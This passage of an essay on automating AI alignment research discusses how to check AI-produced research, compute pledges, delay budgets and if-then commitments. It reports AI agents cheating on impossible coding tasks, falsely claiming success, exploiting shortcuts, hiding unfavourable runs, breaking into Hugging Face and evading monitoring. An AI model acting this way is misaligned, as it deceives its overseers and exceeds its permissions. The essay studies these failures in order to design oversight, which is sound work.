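The fourth step depends partly on reasons given earlier, such as AI systems' unfamiliar mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems can produce so much research that reviewers will have to hurry. Eventually the research may also rely on concepts that people can't follow.

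*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* helps explain the fifth step. A company that wants an AI system to make money can have it trade with a virtual account, then trade with a real one, then try to raise the value of a whole company. Each test is more realistic than the last and only somewhat riskier. Alignment researchers may have no gradual series of tests like this for whether a powerful system would seize control if it could.

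For the sixth step, Bowkis and colleagues consider training AI systems on easier tasks and hoping that the skill carries over to harder ones. For example, an agent might get better at designing honesty tests by learning to predict the results of existing ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will have learned to predict the results of bad tests. People could also use AI systems to help them judge the harder tasks directly, but they may misjudge how the parts fit together, as described earlier.

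Current models sometimes report success they haven't achieved. In tests cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 percent of samples. Testers could spot this easily because they knew the tasks were impossible. In research, people often don't know whether a question has an answer, so a false claim of success would be harder to recognise.

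Leike makes the optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026. He still thinks that people only have to build a good enough alignment researcher, and he expects that they can read its work because alignment is their own field. He argues that they can measure progress in many areas, ask AI systems to repeat the most interesting results many times, and make up for poor research judgment by trying more ideas. He adds that such judgment takes up only a very small part of alignment researchers' working time.

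That last point is weak, because a decision made in an afternoon can shape months of experiments. Leike also concedes that his team made little progress on hard tasks without a clear score, despite working on them for much of 2025. But he is probably right that people will be able to understand most individual papers by a human-level AI researcher. The difficulty is more likely to come from having thousands of them.

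One commenter on the online summary by Bowkis and colleagues expects people to notice that AI-produced research is unreliable and give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change researchers' minds only as much as thousands of human ones would, and the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This is plausible for careful researchers, but a company that wants to release a model has a reason to be less sceptical. Even a careful reader needs some idea of the error rate to decide how much weight to give the work.

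Another commenter, who checks the safety of physical AI systems, points out that engineers can measure how many of the relevant situations a test has covered. This lets them replace some of the vague judgment that a system "seems safe" with a list of what it did in each situation. The commenter adds that engineers have ways to find situations missing from the list, but accepts that this search never proves the list complete and doesn't solve the problem of combining related evidence. Even so, the method makes the hard-to-supervise part of alignment research smaller than Bowkis and colleagues' argument might suggest.

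### Checking whether a result is correct

The simplest check is a held-out test, which uses data that the agent has never seen. It catches methods that work only on familiar examples, but it fails when the new data have the same fault as the old. Anthropic's April agents found shortcuts that also worked on held-out questions. A commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' summary gives an example from finance. Before 2008, banks priced bundles of mortgages using data from years in which house prices had only risen. If analysts had held back part of those data for testing, their models would still have passed.

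Independent replication, in which someone else repeats the work, catches coding errors and lucky results. It is much less useful if the second researcher follows the same flawed design, as the two measurements of brain chemistry show. Replicators learn more if they start from the question and choose their own method. This takes more work, so a developer might reserve it for results that a safety decision depends on.

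A computer-checked proof is the most reliable check where it applies. Bowkis and colleagues note that models sometimes write convincing but false proofs, and a program that verifies every logical step would reject these. But the program can only confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In the 1980s and 1990s, according to the commenter who described the banks, some aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot did what its specification required. The engineers had verified the autopilot against that specification, which did not cover how pilots might misunderstand the autopilot. Likewise, an agent could prove that a model never breaks a formal rule against deception when the rule allows misleading hints.

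### Checking whether the agent worked in good faith

An agent that sees its results before choosing an analysis can pick the one that makes them look best. To prevent this, researchers can make it write down its method, measure of success and planned number of attempts, and freeze that document before any results come in. Anthropic's August study used a version of this. Freezing a method doesn't make it a good one, though. An agent could also run trial experiments before the freeze without reporting them, unless the developer records everything it does.

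*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether an AI classifier could detect three kinds of misconduct in research by AI systems: using test data during training, choosing a flattering measure, and reporting only the best of several results. When the classifier was given only the finished paper, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. When it was also given the code and the logs of the system's actions, it was right 70 to 80 percent of the time. A developer that gives reviewers only the papers therefore makes this kind of misconduct very hard to find.

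Reviewers can also compare the code with the written description. A paper might describe a test on all 500 questions while the code silently skips the 60 on which the model crashed. *SciCoQA* (2026) tested models on a collection of such mismatches. The best models were usually right when they reported a mismatch, but they missed too many to be reliable. Part of the difficulty is that a reviewer who starts from the paper will look only for things the paper mentions. *Dude* (2026) describes a system that also starts from the code. It lists the important things the code does and looks for them in the paper, so it can find steps the paper leaves out. Even a perfect match shows only that the agent described its work accurately, and the work may still be bad.

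### Checking whether anything is missing

Completeness is the hardest of the three questions, and the usual answer is expert review. A good reviewer may notice that a study tested the wrong thing or ignored an obvious explanation. But experts differ widely, and they get tired. A developer can't tell how good its reviewers are from the number of problems they report, because it doesn't know how many there were to find.

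An evaluator can solve part of this by planting errors, as in the sample milestone for June 2027. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, they found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the authors had reported every measure they took, and no AI reviewer asked whether there were other measures.

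Other experiments have produced similar scores. Litvak reports that the best setup in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which covers eight subject areas, found 71.6 percent of the planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. The best reviewers found 71 percent of the astrophysics errors and 81 percent of the machine learning errors. Scores varied widely between models given the same one-sentence instruction, with GPT-5.5 finding 61 percent of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro finding 12 percent. A commitment to "AI review" therefore means very little unless the plan names the reviewer and gives its score.

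Tools help where the model alone is weak. A coding agent that wrote and ran its own checks found 91 percent of the numerical errors in astrophysics, more than any other reviewer. In the same field, reviewers most often missed false descriptions of other people's papers. The only system that always had to fetch and read the cited papers found 47 percent of these, and no other system found more than 27 percent.

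The developer also has to count false alarms. Litvak didn't count them, and in that study, the AI reviewers that found more errors also tended to make more comments overall. Zubeldia and colleagues gave reviewers clean copies of the same papers and found that most reviewers had false-alarm rates below 10 percent.

The larger doubt is whether planted errors resemble natural ones. Litvak's first set of planted errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, so the score depends largely on who plants the errors. He considers correcting for this by using the catch rate on planted errors to estimate the number of real ones. If reviewers catch only 10 percent of a certain kind of planted error, and they find three such errors in real papers, there were probably about thirty. But the method fails for kinds of error that reviewers never catch, because they would find none however many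 there were. Nobody has yet run a large test of this sort on alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues propose one in which an AI system hides errors in a whole collection of papers and people try to find them with AI help.

### How many errors get through

A developer can use seeded errors to estimate how far to trust research that has passed review. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 results, of which 5 percent are flawed. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the flawed results and reject 5 percent of the sound ones.

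- Of the 50 flawed results, reviewers reject 40 and accept 10.
- Of the 950 sound results, they reject about 47 and accept about 903.
- They accept about 913 results in total, so the flawed share is 10 / 913, or about 1.1 percent.

This seems low, but a safety argument may depend on many results at once. If it rests on 30 of them, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are sound is

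(1 − 0.011)³⁰ ≈ 0.72,

or 72 percent. More than a quarter of such arguments would contain at least one flawed result. The table shows how the answer changes with the quality of the review, keeping everything else the same.

| Share of flawed results that reviewers catch | Flawed share of accepted results | Chance that all 30 are sound |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.0% | 21% |
| 30% (Litvak's worst AI reviewer) | 3.7% | 32% |
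| 71% (Litvak's best AI reviewer) | 1.6% | 62% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 72% |

A developer can also improve the chance that all the results it relies on are sound by relying on fewer of them. With ten results instead of 30, and reviewers who catch 80 percent of flaws, that chance rises to 90 percent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents periodically produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found, so that people can check them carefully. But if an agent just picks the ten most important papers, people have to trust its choice.

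### When errors come together

The calculation assumes that a flaw in one result doesn't make flaws in others more likely. This is unrealistic when copies of the same model did all the research. The effect of correlated flaws depends on how the safety argument uses the results.

If the argument needs every result to be sound, shared errors raise its chance of success. In the extreme case, either all 30 results have the same flaw or none does, and the chance that all are sound is about 99 percent instead of 72. But in the remaining 1 percent of cases, every result is flawed and no part of the argument holds.

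Developers usually hope to have several studies supporting the same conclusion, so that one can fail without much harm. Shared errors greatly weaken this protection. If two studies each have a 1.1 percent chance of being flawed and their errors are independent, both will be flawed in about one case in 8,300. If their errors always occur together, both will be flawed in about one case in 91. A developer that wrongly assumed independence in the second situation would underestimate the risk of both being flawed by a factor of about 90.

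Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Together they look very convincing, but all ten may assume the same theory, that a model behaves according to a character it picked up in training. If there is a 5 percent chance that this theory is wrong, more papers that assume it won't reduce that chance.

Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as each other. Suppose a second reviewer, as good as the first, examines every result that the first accepted. If their mistakes are independent, only two of the 50 flawed results get through, and the chance that all 30 results in the safety argument are sound rises to 93 percent. If the second reviewer is in effect a copy of the first, it misses the same ten flawed results and the chance stays at 72 percent. Litvak's experiment suggests that this is a real danger. Running the same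 model three times found no additional errors, while combining models from different companies raised the number of errors found from 71 to 91. A developer should therefore use a competitor's model as its second reviewer, although the seven omissions show that different models can also miss the same problems.

To find shared weaknesses, a developer can require every result to list the datasets, models and assumptions behind it. If three projects used a dataset that turns out to be faulty, the lists show that all three are in doubt. The lists can't include assumptions that nobody has noticed. A commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' summary has built prototypes of such a system, with a "contract" that fixes each project's hypothesis and a script that repeats the work with one click. The commenter doesn't yet find the prototypes more useful than working with agents in the ordinary way.

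### Sample criteria

The criteria below are invented, and a developer would need to adjust the numbers. In every case, reviewers can see the agent's code and a complete record of its work, and no model reviews research by a copy of itself.

**Empirical research**, such as a comparison of methods for reducing sycophancy, meets the criteria for trust if three conditions hold. First, the agent commits to its method and measure of success before it sees any results. Second, another team, using a different company's model, then designs its own test of the same claim on new data and finds at least two-thirds of the reported improvement. Third, the report accounts for every run in the logs, including the failures.

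A proof, such as one guaranteeing that a monitor will see every command an agent gives, must first pass a proof checker. Two researchers who did not work on the proof then write out its assumptions in ordinary language and confirm that each is true of the system the company actually runs.

For direct alignment work, such as removing harmful examples from a model's training data, the agent first makes the change to a copy of the model. A separate team compares the copy with the original on tests the agent has never seen, and people read a random sample of what the agent removed and what it kept. The developer keeps the original data so it can undo the change.

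**Conceptual research**, such as a new definition of honesty or an argument that a model is safe, can be trusted if it meets three criteria. First, in the past six months, the reviewers have found at least 80 percent of the errors and 60 percent of the omissions planted in similar arguments, with no more than two false alarms per argument. Second, the argument lists the assumptions its pieces of evidence share and shows what would remain of the conclusion if each assumption were false. Third, a named person writes down what nobody has been able to check and takes responsibility for the decision to trust the research. If the reviewers haven't reached those scores, people may use the research as a source of ideas and objections, but the developer may not cite it as evidence that a model is safe.

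## Stating the compute, staff and time set aside

Repeating an experiment with another company's model, or having people read what an agent deleted from the training data, takes computing power and staff that a developer could use to make its next model more capable. A plan should therefore state what the developer has set aside for alignment. Outsiders can check that statement only if it fixes six things:

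- *Unit.* Developers often count computing power, or "compute", in GPU-hours, meaning hours of use of one AI chip. An hour on an old chip buys much less research than an hour on a new one, so the statement should name the chip.
- *Denominator.* Ten percent of research compute is a smaller promise than 10 percent of all compute, which includes the chips that serve customers. Even "all" needs a definition. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's $1.8 billion bill for running models in 2024 presumably left out what Microsoft spent on running them for its own products.
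- *Period.* A developer that promises 10 percent over four years could spend almost nothing until the last one.
- *Who may reassign it.* Alignment researchers can't plan a long experiment if a manager can take their chips for a product launch.
- *What counts as alignment work.* Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell.
- *Who audits it.* Someone other than the managers who spend the compute has to see the records.

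### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it founded its Superalignment team and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. It called the team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. It also said this work would be in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

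The team lasted ten months. Sutskever left the company in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

Within days, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...*, cited about six people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to the promised amount. The team had drawn on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and senior managers had routinely refused its requests for extra chips. According to one source, nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth.

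Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost influence after Altman returned. One source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The team still published research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the source said its more ambitious ideas had stalled.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and described an approach with more emphasis on testing models under development. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the team into its wider research arm. Alignment researchers may have more influence when they work beside the people who build the models, but after the team was absorbed, outsiders had no single group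 whose budget they could ask about.

That summer, five American senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that it said yes. In a post reproduced by LatestLY (2024), Altman described the promise as at least 20 percent of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". In September, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, said in written testimony to a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders, 2024).

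In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz quotes an April 2026 New Yorker article, which reported that the team received between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, according to four people who worked on the team or closely with it. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him that the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

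There is strong evidence that the team got far less than 20 percent. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its written promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027, OpenAI never set a yearly minimum, and it said from the start that other teams would contribute. But Altman's later version of the promise is broader than the original. OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, on top of its work on current models, so it can't fairly count all its safety work toward the 20 percent.

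### How growth shrinks a fixed pledge

OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the amount promised would not grow with its later capacity. Suppose a developer has 100 units of capacity, promises 20 of them to alignment, and then triples its capacity every year. The table compares this fixed promise with a promise of 20 percent of each year's capacity.

| Years after the pledge | Total capacity | Share that 20 fixed units make up | Units under a 20 percent share |
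|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 300 | 6.7% | 60 |
| 2 | 900 | 2.2% | 180 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 540 |

After three years, the growing pledge provides 27 times as much compute as the fixed one. If the developer spreads its 20 units over four years, at 5 units a year, alignment's share falls below 0.2 percent. OpenAI may have technically met its pledge by now, because a fifth of its 2023 compute has become a small amount for the company.

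A fixed amount of compute suits a project whose needs are known, but it works poorly for alignment research over several years, because larger models take more compute to train and test. A percentage of research compute grows with the developer's total, but a developer with too few good projects might fill its quota with weak experiments or relabel other work as alignment research. A developer could compromise by promising a fixed number of GPU-hours each quarter or 10 percent of its research compute, whichever is larger.

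The percentage could also rise as models improve. The LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that developers commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 percent figure comes from the share of a nuclear plant's construction cost that goes to safety, which is weak evidence about what AI needs. Tying the budget to capability is still a good idea, because nobody knows how capable models will be on a given date.

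It also matters when the developer uses the compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers later risk. In the main version, when the extra safety compute comes from customers, it is best to use it early. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, using the extra compute this way reduces the chance to 51 percent. These numbers depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. But the reason for using the compute early is plausible, and it counts against leaving most of a four-year pledge until the fourth year.

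Gan also finds that committing compute before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the research also makes models more capable. So uncertainty about methods is a weak reason not to set a budget.

### Deciding what counts

Anthropic has published a more recent figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6 percent of the company's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July. AI-led research and development took about 12 percent, and the two categories may overlap.

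This measurement is much more useful than OpenAI's pledge because it has a clear period and denominator. But a single week may not be typical, since a large training run could easily change the percentages. The denominator also excludes compute used to serve customers. If research took half of all Anthropic's compute, safety work would have used about 3 percent of the total, and "safety" covers more than alignment. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these, but measuring the compute it used in one week does not commit it to any amount for next year.

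OpenAI has been less specific. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment" but gives no number. The one relevant figure OpenAI has published is an estimate in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the model activity it covers. If a developer used half its compute to run models that it monitored this way, the monitors would use another tenth of the total. The developer could then report a safety share of 10 percent without running any alignment experiments. Monitoring is worth doing, but a plan should list it separately from research.

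Research can be hard to classify as either alignment or general AI work. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI's progress on alignment has been closely intertwined with general AI progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, both helped align early AI assistants and made them useful enough to sell.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that companies can't easily get around. They want to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, so they classify doubtful cases as capabilities work. An alignment budget could use the same rule and exclude work that serves both purposes. This would leave out some valuable research, but it would remove the incentive to relabel capabilities work as alignment. They also ignore activities that use very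 little compute, which is sensible for their purpose. But a researcher who spends a month finding a hole in a safety case uses almost no compute, so an alignment plan needs a staff budget as well.

An auditor would need detailed records to check any of this. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the GPU-hours, chip type, model and purpose of each workload, classify the workloads, and publish the totals. They argue that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. That might be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capability research, but it is less reassuring for alignment, because 6 percent of all compute could be more than Anthropic used for safety research that week.

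### Where restricted compute goes

A developer might promise to move compute from capabilities to safety if its models become too dangerous. OpenAI's data from August 2026 suggest that restricting a dangerous model doesn't by itself shift compute to safety.

On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI confined work on it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that, out of every 100 GPUs, the number allocated to Astra-class models fell from about 25.5 to 10.4, while the number allocated to other models rose from about 74.5 to 87.3. About 98 of the 100 were still in use for the same broad kind of work.

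The data cover only one week of reinforcement-learning workloads and don't show how much of the extra work on other models was alignment research. Some of the lost Astra work may have been for safety, because most Astra-class experiments in the preceding weeks had tested new safeguards. Still, researchers evidently found other uses for the chips very quickly. OpenAI draws the same conclusion and argues that any discussion of slowing AI should include what happens to the compute.

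A promise to restrict one model does not guarantee more alignment research, so the plan has to state how the freed chips will be used. It could state, for instance, that at least half of the GPU-hours freed by a restriction will go to alignment projects on a list published in advance, and no more than a quarter to training other models. Without the list, alignment researchers might have no experiments ready when thousands of chips became available. Automated alignment researchers would make it easier to use the chips at short notice, provided that someone could check the results.

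### Staff and the cost of checking

Staffing can fall without any announcement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety remained after steady departures that year. A plan should therefore state how many full-time researchers will work on alignment and how soon the developer will report a shortfall. Seniority matters too, because a compute budget isn't secure if it depends on one executive's standing. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only member of the Superalignment team with enough influence to win compute for it.

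Companies can move people quickly when they consider a problem urgent. In 2026 OpenAI assigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems, according to Brockman. Few people have the expertise to review alignment research, so reviewers are harder to find.

AI agents make this shortage worse by producing much more research to review. Suppose agents spend ten hours on each of 1,000 results, and a person needs four hours to check each one. At the hourly rates in Anthropic's repair study, $4 for an agent and $150 for a researcher, the agents would cost $40,000, not counting their experiments, and the checking would cost $600,000. To finish the checking in a week, the developer would need 100 full-time reviewers, about a sixth of the people who worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025.

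If a program can score the results, people have much less to check, and compute is more likely to be the limit. The same is likely true of experiments on the largest models, which need far more compute than the half-hour training runs that Anthropic's agents used. For conceptual research, the limit will probably be human judgment. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and thinks compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. A plan should therefore budget reviewer-hours separately from GPU-hours. If the reviewers fall behind, the developer should slow the agents down instead of shortening the reviews.

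### Delay as a budget

Some alignment work, such as a test that follows an agent for three weeks, can't be sped up with more compute or staff. Carlsmith lists too little time as one way automated alignment research could fail, even if the AI systems doing it are trustworthy and as good as the best human experts. He thinks extra time would remain extremely valuable, especially if AI capabilities were advancing very fast.

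Gan's model estimates a smaller benefit from delay. In the model, taking compute from customers leaves capability dates unchanged but reduces the risk of catastrophe almost as much as the best of the tested rules that also cut capability research, with a difference of less than one percentage point. However, the model limits how long anyone may delay a new capability, so its results don't cover much longer delays.

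OpenAI has accepted some delay. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it briefly paused some training, and on 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It did not say how long it would wait. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but outsiders can't tell how much delay that would cover. He also thinks action by one company won't be enough.

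A developer could publish a delay budget, meaning the number of weeks it has prepared to delay its next large training run so that alignment researchers can finish their work. An invented example might read: "If the alignment tests for our next model are unfinished on the planned start date, we can postpone its largest training run by 12 weeks without cutting alignment staff or breaking customer contracts. Our head of alignment may use these weeks without the chief executive's approval. During the delay, we will not start any other training run more than a tenth as large."

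The last sentence is there because of the August data. Without that sentence, the developer could postpone one model and use the chips to train another nearly as capable.

The number of weeks shows whether the developer has prepared for a delay. A developer that has promised customers a new model in June will be under great pressure to release one then, regardless of its safety policy. If the tests are still unfinished after the 12 weeks, the developer must keep delaying training and should explain how it will pay for the extra time.

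Automation lets a developer do more alignment research during a delay, but it also lets competitors advance further in that time. If AI agents made alignment research five times faster, eight weeks would allow as much progress as 40 weeks did before. But if competitors' capability research had sped up by the same amount, they would also make 40 weeks' worth of progress in those eight weeks. A developer should therefore decide, before it knows how close its competitors are, how long a delay it will accept.

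## Turning if-then commitments into an alignment plan

A developer that has set aside 12 weeks for delay still has to state what would make it use them. For some dangers, such as AI help with weapons, developers do this in their scaling policies through if-then commitments, which take the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place, or else Z". A developer could make similar commitments about alignment, although they are harder to write and test.

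### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023 and explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The commitment has four parts:

- *Trigger.* The model can give a novice a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
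- *Test.* Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would be to let novices try. Researchers can give people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or simply ask the model questions that are easier than the real job. A model that does badly on the easy questions probably can't do the hard job.
- *Safeguard.* Determined users must reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain a copy of the model. A separate team attacks the protections against misuse, and they count as sufficient only if the team fails.
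- *Consequence.* Without these safeguards, the developer may not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would have to pause development when tests suggested that the trigger was near.

Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments can appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. People who expect dangerous models next year get protection, and those who expect them in thirty years agree to little more than the cost of testing.

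The trigger needs a safety margin because tests and safeguards take time. Suppose a developer needs a safeguard by the time its models can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours. If testing takes two months and building the safeguard takes six, and task length keeps doubling every four months, the length will double twice before the safeguard is ready. The developer should therefore act when its models can complete tasks of

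160 / 2^(8/4) = 40 hours.

Anthropic's scaling policy uses this structure. A model that could help people make chemical or biological weapons needed the ASL-3 protections described earlier, so Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It activated the protections for the relevant models in May 2025. In explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says that the earlier versions pushed it to build stronger safeguards. It also says that it applied the safeguards even when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

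### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy detailed the protections for Anthropic's current models and the next level up, but left later levels largely undefined. Anthropic also committed to pausing development if the required safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment.

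Version 2.0 followed in October 2024, when Anthropic also admitted some small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush.

Version 2.1, from March 2025, was the most relevant to alignment research. It set two separate thresholds for AI research, one for fully automating the work of entry-level researchers and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. Crossing the entry-level threshold would require Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the case also had to explain how Anthropic had reduced those risks "to acceptable levels", which is very open to interpretation.

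In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the entry-level threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. It had partly addressed this problem when it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. This promise was much easier to apply because Anthropic only had to compare each new model with an old one.

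Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious safeguards it recommends to the whole industry. Some former commitments became goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic distinguishes these goals from "hard commitments". Version 3.0 also requires external review of some of the company's risk reports.

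Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were so slow that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. A report by RAND, a research organisation, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

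Anthropic revised the policy three more times that spring. Version 3.1 clarified that its threshold for accelerating AI research means a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. It also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, which does not commit the company to pausing. Version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust a role in external review. Version 3.3, from 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

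The criticism continued in November 2026, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that signers ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the company's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

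Anthropic's reasoning is convincing for security against hostile states, which probably requires a government's help. It is much less convincing for promises that a company can keep alone, such as keeping its agents from reviewing the evidence about their successors. Ambiguous test results aren't a good reason to drop a commitment either, because the commitment can specify what happens when results are unclear, as the one on sabotage reports effectively did.

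But a promise to halt all development means little if the company will abandon it as soon as keeping it becomes expensive. Most of the consequences in an alignment plan should therefore apply to particular research tasks and training runs, with a general pause reserved for the worst cases.

### Three kinds of trigger

An alignment plan needs separate triggers for when AI systems become good at alignment research, when they speed up capabilities research, and when evidence of misalignment appears, because each requires a different response. The commitments below are invented, and the numbers are only starting points.

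The ability to do alignment research is an unusual trigger because the developer should want AI systems to reach it. When AI systems become good at an alignment task, the developer should use them for it, but it might assign them to capabilities work instead, or rely on them without enough checking.

- *Trigger:* Our agents meet the sample milestone for June 2027 by finding at least 80 percent of the errors planted in alignment papers.
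- *Test:* The outside evaluator repeats the milestone's test every three months with new papers.
- *Safeguard:* Within 60 days, agents review every alignment paper we produce, and people recheck a random tenth of the papers.
- *Consequence:* If we haven't given the agents enough computing power to do this, we don't expand their use in capabilities research. If people aren't doing the rechecks, no safety decision relies on a paper that only agents have reviewed.

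**Ability to speed up capabilities research.** Anthropic's threshold is AI compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. This is hard to measure, and the plausible range of METR's estimate for Anthropic runs from well below a doubling to well above it. A company could argue for years about whether it had reached the threshold, so the commitment should specify which estimate counts.

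- *Trigger:* The evaluator's central estimate is that our capabilities are advancing at least twice as fast as before October 2025.
- *Test:* The evaluator examines our training and research records and publishes an estimate every six months.
- *Safeguard:* Before any training run larger than all our earlier ones, we complete a safety case for the run and reduce the backlog of alignment results awaiting review to less than one month's work.
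- *Consequence:* The run doesn't start. We use our delay budget and give the reserved chips to alignment projects on our published list.

METR's central estimate was about 2, so this trigger would probably have fired at Anthropic already. A developer might choose a higher number for that reason, but it would have to defend the choice publicly.

**Evidence of misalignment.** The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deception. It argues that models have now met such conditions, or nearly met them, and that companies should pause. People get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, which is a good reason to write triggers early. But if any apparent deception were enough to require a pause, a lie in a contrived experiment would lead to the same response as an attack on another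 company. A better trigger would specify what the model did and in what setting.

- *Trigger:* During training, testing or real work, an agent gets round a restriction on its internet access, its contact with other agents or our monitoring. Its written reasoning need not show that it meant to.
- *Test:* Monitors cover every run in which a model can use tools. Each month, the evaluator stages 20 such violations, and the monitors must flag at least 19 within 30 minutes.
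- *Safeguard:* We stop the run, and every other run that gives the same model similar access, until we have found out how and why the violation happened and tested a repair.
- *Consequence:* If we can't explain it within 30 days, we don't use that model for alignment research or train a successor from it.

Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments work poorly for harm that builds up over many small incidents. Honest mistakes in AI-produced research may build up this way, with no single paper alarming enough to trigger a commitment. A developer can partly address this by setting a trigger on the overall error rate, for instance by suspending AI review if reviewers catch fewer than 70 percent of planted errors.

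### OpenAI's pause in 2026
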